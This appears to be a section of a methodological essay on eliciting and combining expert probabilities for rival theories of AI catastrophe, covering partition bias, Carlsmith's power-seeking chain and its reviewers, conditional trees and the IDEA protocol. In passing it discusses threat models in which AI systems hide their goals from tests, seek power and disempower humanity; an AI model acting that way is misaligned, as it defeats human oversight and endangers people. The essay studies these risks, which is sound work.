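|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Battery, fuel, other engine problems | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 16 mechanics | Battery, fuel, other engine problems | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The last column is the total that people who saw the full tree (93 students and 13 mechanics) gave to the missing branches and "all other problems" together. This total comes from those people's opinions, not from repair records. The experiment therefore shows that the answers depended on the diagram, but it doesn't show which diagram gave more accurate answers.

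People gave the surplus to the branches they could see. In the first student group, the battery rose from 26% to 43% and the fuel system from 19% to 31%, so the battery remained about 1.4 times as important. That is reassuring for anyone who follows Salmon and compares only named theories. In the second group, however, the starting system fell from 1.35 times as important as the ignition to almost equally important. Shortening a list can therefore distort comparisons between the named options as well as the estimate for the catch-all.

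In a second study, Slovic and colleagues found that people who saw a shortened tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start, whatever the cause. If the same is true of AI, experts who see a short list of theories before giving their P(doom) will give lower numbers than experts who see a long list.

A list can mislead by splitting a cause into separate entries as well as by leaving it out. Fischhoff and colleagues found that people thought a branch more important when it was shown as two. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) explains such results by proposing that people judge the probability of a description, not of the event itself. A description draws support from the evidence and examples it brings to mind, and its judged probability is its support divided by the total support for it and its alternatives. "Misuse of AI" may bring one or two stories to mind.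 "Engineered pandemics, permanent dictatorship or some other misuse of AI" brings more, although it covers the same events. In Tversky and Koehler's experiments, unpacking a hypothesis in this way raised its judged probability, and unpacking the alternative lowered it.

They also found the effect weaker when people judged frequencies, so an organiser might ask "in how many of 100 AI catastrophes would war be the cause?" instead of asking for a probability. This is easy to do but may not help much, because the students and mechanics were already answering in that form.

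Craig Fox and Robert Clemen described a related tendency, partition dependence, in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005). They showed that people's probabilities lean towards an equal split over whatever options the questioner lists. They suggested that people start from an "ignorance prior", which gives every option the same probability, and then adjust it too little for what they know. The starting probability is 25% with four options and 10% with ten.

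The wording of a question alone can change the starting point. In experiments that Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich published in 2003, one group judged whether Sunday would be hotter than every other day of the week, which suggests two possibilities. Another group judged whether the hottest day would be Sunday, which suggests seven. Over a set of such questions, 49% of people given the second kind of wording gave exactly the equal-split answer for the longer list, against 19% of those given the first. Relevant information did not remove the effect. After reading part of a recommendation letter for a job applicant, people put the applicant's chance of success at a median of 40% under one wording and 23% under the other.

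Those groups were small, with 20 to 53 people answering each version of a probability question. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated four of the studies with 603 Americans recruited online and judged the replication mostly successful. The effect appeared for the recommendation letter and most of the other probability questions, but it was weaker than in the original studies. They found no consistent support for it in one probability question or in a study of choices between bets. So the tendency is probably real, but changing a few words may influence answers less than the early papers implied. A survey of AI theories shows experts its list of options, which is a much stronger hint than a change of wording.

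Having money at stake doesn't remove the tendency either. The Journalist's Resource describes an experiment in which participants traded bets on the temperature in the German city of Münster. They priced a bet on 20 to 23.9 degrees Celsius at 0.354 and a bet on anything higher at 0.496, for a total of 0.85. A single bet on more than 20 degrees covered the same temperatures but traded at 0.707. The gaps were larger for bets on finance and sport.

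Experts on AI may do better than students. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports that people who knew more about a subject made smaller errors when branches were missing from a fault tree, although they still didn't adjust fully. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, which models how people arrive at probabilities, notes that the lean towards equal shares is stronger in people who know less. Respondents to the 2020 survey knew the literature well, but the median respondent was far from sure of the answers. They also had no past AI catastrophes to learn from, whereas a mechanic has seen hundreds of cars that wouldn't start.

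### The 50% for misaligned AI

The most quoted result of the 2020 survey is that the median respondent gave a total of 50% to the three options concerning misaligned AI. The survey listed six options, so someone who knew nothing and divided the probability equally would also have given those three 50%.

Respondents probably did not answer this way, because most individual answers were far from an equal division. For example, 77% of respondents gave 5% or less to at least one scenario.

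However, partition dependence can distort answers without making them equal. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* describes a model in which a judged probability mixes the person's real support for an event with an equal share. In its simplest form:

p = (1 − a) × s + a × (1/n)

Here p is the answer, s is the probability the person would give without any pull from the list, n is the number of options, and a is the strength of the pull, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).

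In this model, the lowest possible answer on a list of six is a/6, where a is the pull, and it occurs when an option has no real support. Anyone who gave some option 5% or less, as 77% of the respondents did, must therefore have had a pull of at most 30%, since 0.3/6 is 5%.

The equal share for the three misaligned-AI options together is 50%. If s is also 50%, the answer will be 50% however strong the pull is, so the coincidence is almost no evidence about whether the list influenced the answer. Changing the list would expose any influence. If misaligned AI were one option out of four, the equal share would fall to 25%, and a 30% pull toward it would lower the median from 50% to 42.5%.

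An organiser could test this by giving experts different lists at random. These are the totals for misaligned AI that the model predicts if the real figure is 50%:

| List | No pull | Pull of 30% | Equal division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three options for misaligned AI, plus war, misuse and other | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| One option for misaligned AI, plus war, misuse and other | 50% | 42.5% | 25% |
| One option for misaligned AI, two for war, two for misuse, plus other | 50% | 40% | 17% |

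A fourth group could see a list that omits misuse. If experts handle omissions well, this group's figure for "other" should rise by as much as the other groups give to misuse. This group matters because the formula doesn't account for people forgetting what isn't on the page. Students gave 14% to "all other problems", but a pull towards equal shares among four options would have raised that figure towards 25%, so forgetting must also have had an effect. Changing a list of AI theories could therefore have a larger effect than the table suggests.

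The test would need more experts than most of these surveys have had. If individual totals for misaligned AI have a standard deviation of 25 points, which is only a guess, detecting a 10-point difference between two lists would take about 100 people per list. The 2020 survey had 75 respondents in all. Giving each expert both lists, some weeks apart and in random order, would require fewer people because it compares each person with themselves. But some would remember their first answers and repeat them.

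### Better lists

Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell tried to avoid gaps by building their list as a tree of questions. *TASRA* (2023), their taxonomy of large-scale harms to society from AI, uses the logic of a fault tree. It starts from the condition that AI has caused such a harm. The questions are then whose actions led to it, whether those people were unified, and whether they acted deliberately. Every answer leads to another question or to one of six types of harm, so every case fits one of the types. For example, one type covers harms from many creators, none of them clearly accountable, and another covers the use of AI as a weapon by states. Critch and Russell contrast this with an earlier taxonomy by Roman Yampolskiy, which had no category for harms with many creators and no clear accountability because it rested on the assumption that the makers of an AI system share one intention.

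They also point out that an exhaustive classification isn't necessarily useful. Sorting harms by whether they happen on a prime-numbered day of the month, for example, would cover every harm but be uninformative. Their own types are based on questions about accountability, so they don't match the theories of AI catastrophe. A takeover by a misaligned AI could fall under harm that its makers failed to foresee or harm that they knowingly risked, and an expert's probabilities for those two types would not show how likely she thought a takeover was.

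An organiser could build a similar tree from questions about causes. The first question would be whether the main cause was an AI system pursuing goals that nobody had given it. If so, the next would be whether there was one such system or several. If not, the next would be whether people intended the harm and, if they did, whether they did it in a war between states. The order of the questions determines how to classify mixed cases, so a war that a misaligned AI provoked would count under misaligned AI. But this tree has five endings, two of them for misaligned AI, so an equal division would now give misaligned AI 40%. The tree also doesn't solve the problem of unconceived alternatives. An unimagined accident would belong under harm that nobody intended, but an expert who reaches that ending will probably think of gradual disempowerment and rate only that.

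In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne list ways for humanity to survive rather than ways for it to be destroyed. They consider an argument for doom with two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false. The first is false if the science proves too hard or humanity bans the research. The second is false if the systems' goals keep them from destroying humanity or if people reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. The paper calls these the four main paths to survival and estimates P(doom) as the probability that all four fail.

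The division by premises is exhaustive, but the division within each premise may not be. For instance, a list might omit the possibility that several powerful AI systems hold one another in check, even though none of them is safe by itself. Omitting a path to survival makes P(doom) too high, and omitting a path to catastrophe tends to make it too low. If a list of paths to survival and a list of paths to catastrophe give very different totals for P(doom), at least one of them is misleading.

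An organiser can do the same for conditional probabilities by asking about one set of catastrophes with two differently divided lists and then regrouping the answers under common headings. If misaligned AI gets 50% on one list and 40% on the other, the organiser should report a range of 40% to 50%, and readers should ignore any difference between theories that is smaller than the gap between the two lists' results. When experts use their own lists, somebody has to translate between those lists, which is the subject of *Combining the Opinions of Experts Who Partition Events Differently*.

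A statistical correction is also possible once a test with random lists has measured the pull. Rearranging the formula gives s = (p − a/n) / (1 − a). With a pull of 30% and six options, an answer of 12% for war becomes (12 − 5)/0.7 = 10%, and an answer of 20% for "other" becomes about 21%. But an answer of 2% becomes −4%, which can't be a probability, so one value of a can't be right for everybody. Prava, Clemen and colleagues (2016), in *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys*, still favour model-based corrections, because they found that such biases survived careful questionnaire design. Their surveys were about numerical quantities, and nobody seems to have tried the method on theories of AI catastrophe.

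Organisers can limit the effect of the pull towards equal shares without using statistics. The pull distorts answers least when the options are about equally likely, so organisers can split a theory that most people find probable and merge those that few take seriously. This helps less when experts disagree as much as they did in 2020, because the same list will not be balanced for all of them. Organisers can also ask experts to write down what they would include under "other" before they see the list, and to put a probability on each item. That would at least separate the scenarios that some experts have already thought of from the catch-all.

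## Splitting a theory into premises and conditional steps

An organiser doesn't have to ask for a theory's probability in one go. Another method is to write the theory as a chain of premises, ask experts how likely each premise is if all the earlier ones are true, and multiply the answers. For premises A₁ to Aₙ:

P(A₁ and … and Aₙ) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × P(A₃ | A₁ and A₂) × … × P(Aₙ | A₁ and … and Aₙ₋₁)

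This rule holds even when the premises depend on one another, as long as experts actually assume the earlier premises when they judge the later ones. If the last premise is that a catastrophe results, the product is P(C and Tᵢ), the probability that a catastrophe happens in the way the theory describes. The separate answers also show which steps an expert doubts.

### Six premises about power-seeking AI

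The best-known chain comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which Carlsmith wrote in 2021 while working at Open Philanthropy. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power (such as scientific research, strategy or hacking), make and carry out plans, and understand reasonably well what they could achieve by gaining power over people. Carlsmith calls these APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware", and asks what will happen by 2070.

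| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in such ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
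| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The third premise gets a low probability because Carlsmith was unsure how often a dangerous system would look attractive. Tests should expose many dangerous systems before anyone deploys them, unless the systems hide their goals, and developers have reasons to avoid a product that might act against them. The fifth is low because people might still recall the products, pass new laws and regain control after $1 trillion in damage, which is only about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas.

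In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the premises. He could have done so without changing his mind much about any of them, because raising each of the first five by about 15% of its value, to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, doubles the product. When he tried low and high values for every premise, he got totals from about 1% to about 40%. Even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he was thinking about, so the difference between 5% and 10% is not very informative.

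### Same total, different doubts

Open Philanthropy asked other people to review Carlsmith's argument and give their own probabilities. It published 12 of these reviews between 2021 and 2023. Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, then put nearly the same questions to 21 of them. The table compares Carlsmith's figures with the range of the reviewers' answers, the full answers of two reviewers (the philosopher David Wallace and an anonymous software engineer on an AI research team), and the superforecasters' medians from May 2023.

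| Premise | Carlsmith | All reviewers | Wallace | Engineer | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems possible | 65% | 10% to over 99% | 10% | 90% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 20% to 90% | 80% | 50% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 40% | 0.1% to 80% | 30% | 80% | 58% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 10% to 95% | 95% | 10% | 25% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | Under 1% to 95% | 75% | 90% | 5% |
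| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 50% to 98% | No answer | 70% | 40% |
| Overall | 5% | 0.00002% to over 77% | 2% | 2% | 1% |

(The ranges leave out one answer to the sixth premise, from a reviewer who may have misread it. Nate Soares of MIRI, who gave the highest total, merged several premises, so only his answer to the first is in the ranges.)

Wallace and the engineer both put the overall risk at 2%, but for nearly opposite reasons. Wallace doubted that anyone would be able to build APS systems by 2070. The engineer thought someone almost certainly would, but expected warning signs to prompt a response before the damage reached $1 trillion. If somebody built such a system now, the engineer's other answers would imply a risk of about 2.5%. Wallace's would imply about 17%, roughly seven times as high, leaving aside the premise that he didn't answer.

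In the April 2026 version of their paper, Growiec and Prettner collected forecasts of when AI will be able to do every economically valuable task better than people. The expected dates ranged from 2027 to 2047. Carlsmith's definition is different, but the three reviewers who gave his first premise 30% or less would probably have to raise that estimate now, which would also raise their overall probabilities.

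The philosopher David Thorstad had the lowest total, almost entirely because of two answers. He gave 0.1% to the premise about alignment and 0.5% to disempowerment, while his other four answers multiply to about 4%. Because the answers are multiplied together, raising one from 0.1% to 1% changes the total as much as raising another from 10% to 100%. An organiser should therefore question experts most carefully about their smallest answers, which people also find the hardest to judge.

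The superforecasters' medians for the first three premises multiply to 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%, so they were more convinced than he was that people would build powerful systems and find them hard to align. For the last three premises, their medians multiply to 0.5%, compared with his 25%. They mostly doubted that such systems would do enormous damage and that humanity would then fail to recover.

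The superforecasters also gave only a 40% probability to the premise that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith regards that premise as largely a question of ethics, and superforecasters have no special track record on ethical questions. Another reviewer, Leopold Aschenbrenner, gave it 50% because he thought the values of AI systems that had escaped control might be only slightly wrong, or even better than human values.

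### Long chains and low totals

People are reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so each extra premise tends to lower the probability of the whole theory. Someone who never goes above 80% can't give a chain of three premises more than 51%, a chain of six more than 26%, or a chain of ten more than 11%. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. It matters even more when the aim is to compare theories, because the theory its author wrote out in the most detail will look the least likely.

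In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares agrees that the risk is at least 5% but calls that number much too low. One of his complaints is that Carlsmith lists what must go wrong for humanity to lose rather than what must go right for it to survive. This choice can change the estimate. A cautious expert who gives 80% to each of five steps will put the risk at 33% if the steps are failures required for catastrophe, but at 67% if they are successes required for survival.

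Carlsmith replied to the general worry with shorter and reworded versions of his argument. One has three premises: APS systems become possible (65%), safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones (35%), and the dangerous ones cause an existential catastrophe (20%). The product is again about 5%. Carlsmith admitted that this was weak evidence, since he had grown used to thinking in six steps and had tried to make the versions agree. He also restated the premises positively, as claims about what won't go wrong. That doesn't answer Soares's complaint, because in this version humanity still survives if any single step toward catastrophe doesn't happen.

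A better test is to ask people for the total directly and compare it with the product of their answers. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the more pessimistic reviewers, put the overall risk at 65%, but his six answers multiply to 44%. The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2%, while the median of their overall estimates was 1%. Part of the superforecasters' gap may arise only because medians of separate answers needn't multiply to the median total. Most of the other reviewers gave totals that match their products almost exactly, but this is weak evidence that the two methods agree, since many of them probably got the total by multiplying. The evidence suggests that splitting the risk into steps lowers some people's totals, but it doesn't show that their direct estimates are more accurate.

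Without a chain of steps, people who judge a catastrophe as a single story can easily forget that if it needs six things to go wrong, it is less likely than any one of them. Carlsmith makes the same point about compressing an argument into very few premises. An organiser could ask each expert for a direct estimate as well as a probability for each step, show them the gap between the direct estimate and the one calculated from the steps, and let them decide which to revise.

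### Forgetting to assume the earlier premises

Multiplying the premises' probabilities requires each one to be conditional on the earlier premises, but experts may not estimate them that way. Carlsmith warns that it is hard to imagine fully what one would believe if the earlier premises had turned out true. An expert may instead estimate the probability of the fifth premise based on the world as it seems today.

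A made-up case shows how much this can matter. Suppose the world is either careful or careless about AI, with equal probability. In a careful world each of six premises has a 20% chance of being true, and in a careless world each has an 80% chance. Someone who judges every premise separately will say 50% six times and get a product of 1.6%. The correct figure is:

½ × 0.2⁶ + ½ × 0.8⁶ ≈ 13%

The difference arises because each true premise is evidence that people are careless, which makes the next premise more likely. For example, if AI systems in Carlsmith's chain have already caused $1 trillion of damage, people ignored the warning signs or responded badly, so an expert should also expect a worse response when judging the fifth premise. Kokotajlo gave that premise 95% and was pessimistic about how well society would respond.

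Conditional questions are also strange for someone who rejects an early premise. Thorstad gave the third premise 0.1%, so his answers to the next three describe a world he thought almost impossible. If he found himself in that world, he would have learned that he had badly misjudged AI, and he might distrust his other opinions too. An organiser could first ask such experts what would have had to happen for the premise to be true, and then ask about the next premise.

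Engineers who calculate other kinds of risk face the same problem. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) points out that simple ways of combining the probabilities in a safety argument often assume that the steps are independent. A Bayesian network, a diagram of claims with arrows showing what depends on what, can represent the links explicitly, but it needs many more numbers. A yes-or-no claim that depends on five others needs 32 probabilities, one for each combination of their answers, whereas Carlsmith asked for six in total. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) lists the difficulty of getting well-calibrated figures from experts as an obstacle to using these networks for AI.

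### One route at a time

A chain gives the probability of one route to catastrophe. Carlsmith's chain leaves out people who misuse AI and misaligned systems that do harm without seeking power. It also leaves out some disasters caused by power-seeking AI. For instance, somebody might build an APS system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith thought such cases might add one or two percentage points to his 5%.

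To compare theories, an organiser needs a chain for each, or at least an estimate of the total risk. One of the reviewers, the forecaster Eli Lifland, put Carlsmith's route at 30% and existential catastrophe from AI by any route at 35% to 40%. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a conditional probability of 75% to 86% that power-seeking AI is the explanation if a catastrophe happens. An organiser can therefore compare the result from chains with an expert's direct estimate of the conditional probability, although nobody seems to have asked the same experts for both.

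Some theories suit chains better than others. Murray and colleagues break a cyberattack scenario into the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes, the chance that each step succeeds and the damage from a successful attack. They don't claim that their method works for diffuse risks that build up over time, and gradual disempowerment is such a risk. To write it as a chain, an organiser would have to invent thresholds, such as the year in which most government revenue comes from taxes on AI firms, and the answers would depend on the thresholds chosen.

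Growiec and Prettner's model has four components (arrival, takeover, misalignment and failure of correction) and extends the single chain slightly by adding up two paths. They note that it still omits accidents and deliberate misuse, so the total risk from AI should be higher than the model allows for. They found no expert estimates of the four components, and nobody seems to have asked a panel for any since. Arrival has the most related data, because surveys and forecasting platforms have long asked when very capable AI will arrive.

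The estimates from Carlsmith's reviewers can't fill the gap, because his chain puts the steps in a different order. He asks first whether AI systems have dangerous goals and then whether they take power. In Growiec and Prettner's model the takeover comes first, and it may be voluntary, as when firms and governments hand decisions to AI systems to keep up with competitors. An expert could think a voluntary takeover almost certain and, without contradiction, give Carlsmith's fifth premise a probability of 5%. The questions would have to specify which kind of takeover they cover before anyone could use the answers.

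### Does uncertainty about the steps make the risk smaller?

In 2022 a health economist writing as Froolow argued that people who multiply their best guesses overestimate the risk. Froolow entered the argument in an essay contest run by the Future Fund, a charitable foundation that had put the probability of catastrophe at 15% if advanced AI arrived. Froolow asked people interested in AI risk questions modelled on Carlsmith's premises. Of the 42 who replied, 14 considered themselves at least marginally expert.

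Multiplying the typical answers gave a risk of 18.7%. Froolow then borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used to estimate the number of alien civilisations. A computer picked one respondent's answer to the first question at random, another's to the second, and so on, then multiplied them, repeating this 5,000 times. Slightly more than half of the products were below 3%, and about 5% were above 50%. Low products were so common because a single answer near zero makes the whole product near zero, and the other answers can't raise it because no probability exceeds 100%. Froolow gave 1.6% as the summary figure and concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is low.

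Critics in the essay's comments accepted the calculation but rejected the conclusion. The 1.6% is a geometric mean of the odds, a kind of average that very low values strongly influence. The ordinary average of the 5,000 products stayed close to the Future Fund's 15%. If you think the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 30%, the probability of a catastrophe is about 15%, and that is the figure to use when deciding how much to spend on prevention. The geometric mean of the odds would give about 2%. There are arguments for using it to combine different people's opinions, but one commenter asked what it could mean as an average over possible worlds.

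The critics also objected that Froolow treated Carlsmith's chain as the correct structure and was uncertain only about its numbers. Other routes to catastrophe could add to the risk. Froolow agreed that the probability of something going badly wrong after the invention of AI was substantially higher than 1.6%, and defended the figure only for the contest's narrow case, in which an AI system escapes human control.

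Mixing different people's answers has another problem, which Carlsmith's reviewers illustrate. Nine of them answered all six questions, and the products of each reviewer's own answers average about 11%. Drawing the answer for each step from a randomly chosen reviewer, as Froolow did, gives products that average only 5.6%. The average is lower because reviewers who were pessimistic about one premise tended to be pessimistic about the others, and random drawing breaks up these sets of answers. The mixed products don't describe anybody's view, whether the pattern reflects real links between the premises or only the reviewers' temperaments.

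Froolow's survey is more useful for finding the step that matters most. Respondents who called themselves experts differed from the rest mainly on whether humanity could contain an AI system that had begun to misbehave. The experts put the chance of failure at three in four, while the others put it at about one in two. In the simulations, the answer to this question was also one of the best predictors of whether the overall probability was low or high. Carlsmith and the superforecasters also disagreed most on this step.

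### Trees of future events

Premises such as "alignment is much harder" are vague, and nobody may ever know for certain whether they were true. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a different kind of breakdown that the Forecasting Research Institute tried. Each branching point in a conditional tree is an event that people will be able to check, and the organisers ask forecasters how their view of the final outcome would change if the event happened and if it didn't.

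The final outcome in this case was AI causing the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. Between May 2022 and October 2023, the researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. They asked each person for events that had at least a 10% chance of happening, in some cases given an earlier event in the tree, and that would greatly change the person's estimate of the final outcome. They turned the suggestions into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters estimated the probability of each event, and of the final outcome if the event did or did not happen. The researchers then ranked the questions by how much the answers could be expected to change a forecaster's estimate.

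The three probabilities have to fit together. If U is the final outcome and E the event:

P(U) = P(E) × P(U | E) + P(not E) × P(U | not E)

For example, the experts' average for U was 17%. If an expert gives U that probability, gives the event a 20% chance, and says the event would raise U to 45%, the expert must also accept that U would fall to 10% if the event didn't happen. Carlsmith's chain has no such check, because it includes only the branch on which every premise is true.

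In the superforecasters' ranking, the most informative event was AI causing large-scale deaths, followed by an ineffectual response. The second was AI cutting people off from ordinary institutions, for instance by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year. Among the questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting platforms.

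The superforecasters tended to value questions about concrete harm, whereas the experts preferred questions about AI capabilities and whether people had aligned AI. If that difference is real, the two groups will react differently to the same news. Several years without serious harm might reassure the superforecasters but not an expert who was waiting for a solution to alignment. But the groups were tiny, and McCaslin and colleagues call the evidence weak. All the experts were highly concerned about AI and all the superforecasters were relatively sceptical, so the difference may come from their views about the risk rather than their training.

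The researchers also constructed the diagram of the experts' views. Because the experts had answered different sets of questions, the researchers multiplied the group's average of 17% by the average change that each event produced. The result may not match any individual expert's beliefs. The Forecasting Research Institute has posted a public version, Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), in which anyone can forecast the extinction question and the four most informative events.

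These events are evidence about the danger, but they need not cause it. A failed attempt by an AI system to seize power would kill nobody, but it would be evidence for theories of takeover over theories of war. An organiser could therefore ask how each event would change the probabilities of the rival theories, whereas McCaslin and colleagues asked only about extinction. Their definition of extinction excludes any catastrophe that leaves more than 5,000 people alive, which rules out most versions of gradual disempowerment and permanent dictatorship.

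The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project set out to cover the whole debate in one graph. Its members, who included Ben Cottier, Daniel Eth and David Manheim, started from a diagram of the main disagreements about AI risk that Cottier had drawn with Rohin Shah. They chose the branches by reading the literature and talking to experts. The claims in the graph concern how people might build highly capable AI, whether its abilities would jump suddenly, whether training would produce systems with goals of their own, and how far safety research would help. These claims lead to several kinds of failure, so one answer about sudden jumps can affect every theory that depends on it. If each theory had a separate chain, somebody would have to adjust each one by hand.

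The project published the structure in 2022, along with software that accepts probabilities for the claims. Froolow expected the project to supply better numbers than the survey of 42 people, but it doesn't seem to have published a full set of expert estimates. The graph is still useful for seeing which disagreements bear on which theories. Filling it in would take far more of each expert's time than answering Carlsmith's six questions.

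### Weighting rival models

Earthquake scientists use a related tool, the logic tree, when they disagree about which scientific model is correct. To work out how often the ground at a site will shake harder than a building can withstand, they need a model of where earthquakes start and a model of how the shaking weakens with distance. Several models of each kind may fit the data about equally well. At each branching point the experts give every rival model a weight, and the weights at that point total 100%. The weight of a complete path is the product of the weights along it, and the final estimate is the weighted average:

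λ = w₁λ₁ + w₂λ₂ + … + wₙλₙ

λᵢ is the yearly rate of dangerous shaking according to path i, and wᵢ is the weight of that path. Suppose experts give two models of earthquake sources weights of 70% and 30%, and two models of shaking weights of 60% and 40%. Multiplying these weights gives the four paths weights of 42%, 28%, 18% and 12%. If the paths' rates are 1, 3, 2 and 6 dangerous events every 10,000 years, the weighted rate is 2.34 events every 10,000 years.

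The same formula works for AI when the models are rival answers to one question. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, an expert who gave them weights of 70% and 30% could combine LEAP's medians for a catastrophe by 2100, 2% under slow progress and 10% under rapid progress, into 4.4%. The formula doesn't work for the theories' causal claims, because more than one of them can be true. AI may both weaken the restraints on war and develop goals that nobody intended. If the probabilities of those two claims had to total 100%, an expert who believes both would have to understate at least one.

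Seismologists dispute what the weights mean. Julian Bommer and Frank Scherbaum argued in 2008 that the weights are not strictly probabilities, because the models on a tree usually overlap and don't cover every possibility. Two models may share most of their data, and all are simplifications that nobody believes are exactly true. On this view, a weight reflects how much merit experts see in a model. Roger Musson of the British Geological Survey replied in 2012 that the weights, properly understood, are probabilities that each model is the best one available.

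The formula treats the weights as probabilities even if the experts meant something else, so the dispute affects the result. Suppose experts score two models 8 and 4 out of 10 for quality. Rescaled to total 100%, the scores become weights of 67% and 33%. If eight more models each score 6, the best model's weight falls to 13% and the worst model's to 7%. The estimate is then almost a plain average of all ten, even if the experts strongly prefer the first. Scherbaum and Nicolas Kuehn warned in 2011 that analysts may mistake this insensitivity to the experts' preferences for a sign that their results are robust.

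A survey of AI theories could go wrong in the same way if some experts took "probability" to mean how respectable a theory is. Musson's question would avoid that, but it measures only which theory on the list is best, so the organiser would still need a separate question about the catch-all.

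## Questioning the experts and testing their judgement

Experts who are asked for probabilities may misread a question, defer to a well-known colleague or claim more certainty than they have. The IDEA protocol, a modified form of the Delphi method, is designed to limit these errors. Its name stands for its four steps: investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) used the protocol to estimate how much AI would help criminals who attack small and medium-sized businesses with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

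### The IDEA protocol, step by step

Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The model of the attack had ten factors, such as the number of criminal groups. The experts estimated each factor for five levels of AI ability, so each had 50 estimates to make. The organisers described each level by the hardest task that the AI could reliably solve in a test of hacking skills.

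In the first step, "investigate", each expert studied the model and the background material, made estimates alone and wrote down their reasons. The organisers then collated the answers and identified the largest disagreements. In the second step, the experts discussed these disagreements in an online workshop, where superforecasters questioned their reasoning. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), which reports an earlier trial on a single stage of an attack, explains that the discussion is for sharing evidence and clearing up ambiguous language, not for reaching a consensus. In the third step, everyone estimated again in private and could keep their original figures. Finally, the organisers combined the second set of estimates mathematically.

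A discussion like this would probably have exposed the confusion in the 2020 survey over which nuclear wars counted as AI catastrophes. But Murray and colleagues say the protocol can take up to a month of an expert's part-time work for one model.

Each estimate in the protocol has four parts, which the expert gives in this order:

1. the lowest plausible value
2. the highest plausible value
3. a best guess
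4. the expert's confidence, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between the first two

People who begin with a best guess tend to stay close to it when they set the lower and upper limits. Starting with the limits makes them think about why the value might be very low or very high before they choose a best guess.

Because experts choose their own confidence levels, the organiser has to convert the intervals to a common level before comparing them. Suppose an expert gives limits of 10% and 40%, a best guess of 20% and a confidence of 60%. A simple way to get an 80% interval is to multiply the distance from the best guess to each limit by 80/60, which moves the limits to about 7% and 47%. Murray and colleagues instead fitted a probability curve to each expert's four answers.

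### Does it reduce overconfidence?

An expert is overconfident if the true value falls inside their 80% intervals less than 80% of the time. Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, tested the four-part question in three studies. In two of them, with 21 and 24 participants, epidemiologists and public health experts answered questions about rates of infectious disease. In the third, 34 ecologists and biologists answered questions about populations of marine invertebrates.

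On average, the experts' 80% intervals contained the true value 68.1% of the time, so the experts were overconfident by 11.9 percentage points. Speirs-Bridge and colleagues call this a substantial improvement on previous studies, but those studies had different participants and questions. A fairer comparison is with a three-part question, in which the organiser fixes the confidence level and the expert gives only the limits and a best guess. In the second and third studies, the four-part question did better by 0.61 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 1.18). The fourth part therefore probably helps, but the benefit could be very small.

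These results concern only the form of the question. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial of all four steps of the protocol, in which 76 participants in eight groups forecast 14 events on the Great Barrier Reef. It presents the trial as a demonstration that the protocol can improve judgements within ordinary limits of time and money. Researchers could check those forecasts later, which they can't do with theories of AI catastrophe.

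The ransomware study doesn't provide further evidence that the protocol reduces overconfidence, because nobody knows the true values. Murray and colleagues could only compare the width of each expert's intervals with how far that expert's best guesses were from the group's average. An expert who disagrees with the others arguably has reason to be less certain. The correlation between the two measures averaged 0.38, but it was 0.8 for some experts and 0.08 for others. One expert gave identical estimates for all five levels of AI ability on one factor. Another estimate was three times lower than the figure for criminals without AI, perhaps because the expert had overlooked that figure.

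The fourth question also changes its meaning when the subject is a theory of catastrophe. Criminals attempt each stage of a ransomware attack many times, so the stage has a success rate, and an expert's interval either contains that rate or doesn't. The probability that the explanation is war, given that an AI catastrophe has happened, is itself a degree of belief, so there is no such rate for an interval to contain. If an expert is 80% confident that this probability lies between 10% and 40%, no event could confirm it. An organiser could instead ask for the range in which the expert would expect their answer to lie after another month of study. This would at least separate settled opinions from guesses, and the organiser could test the ranges by asking the same experts again a month later.

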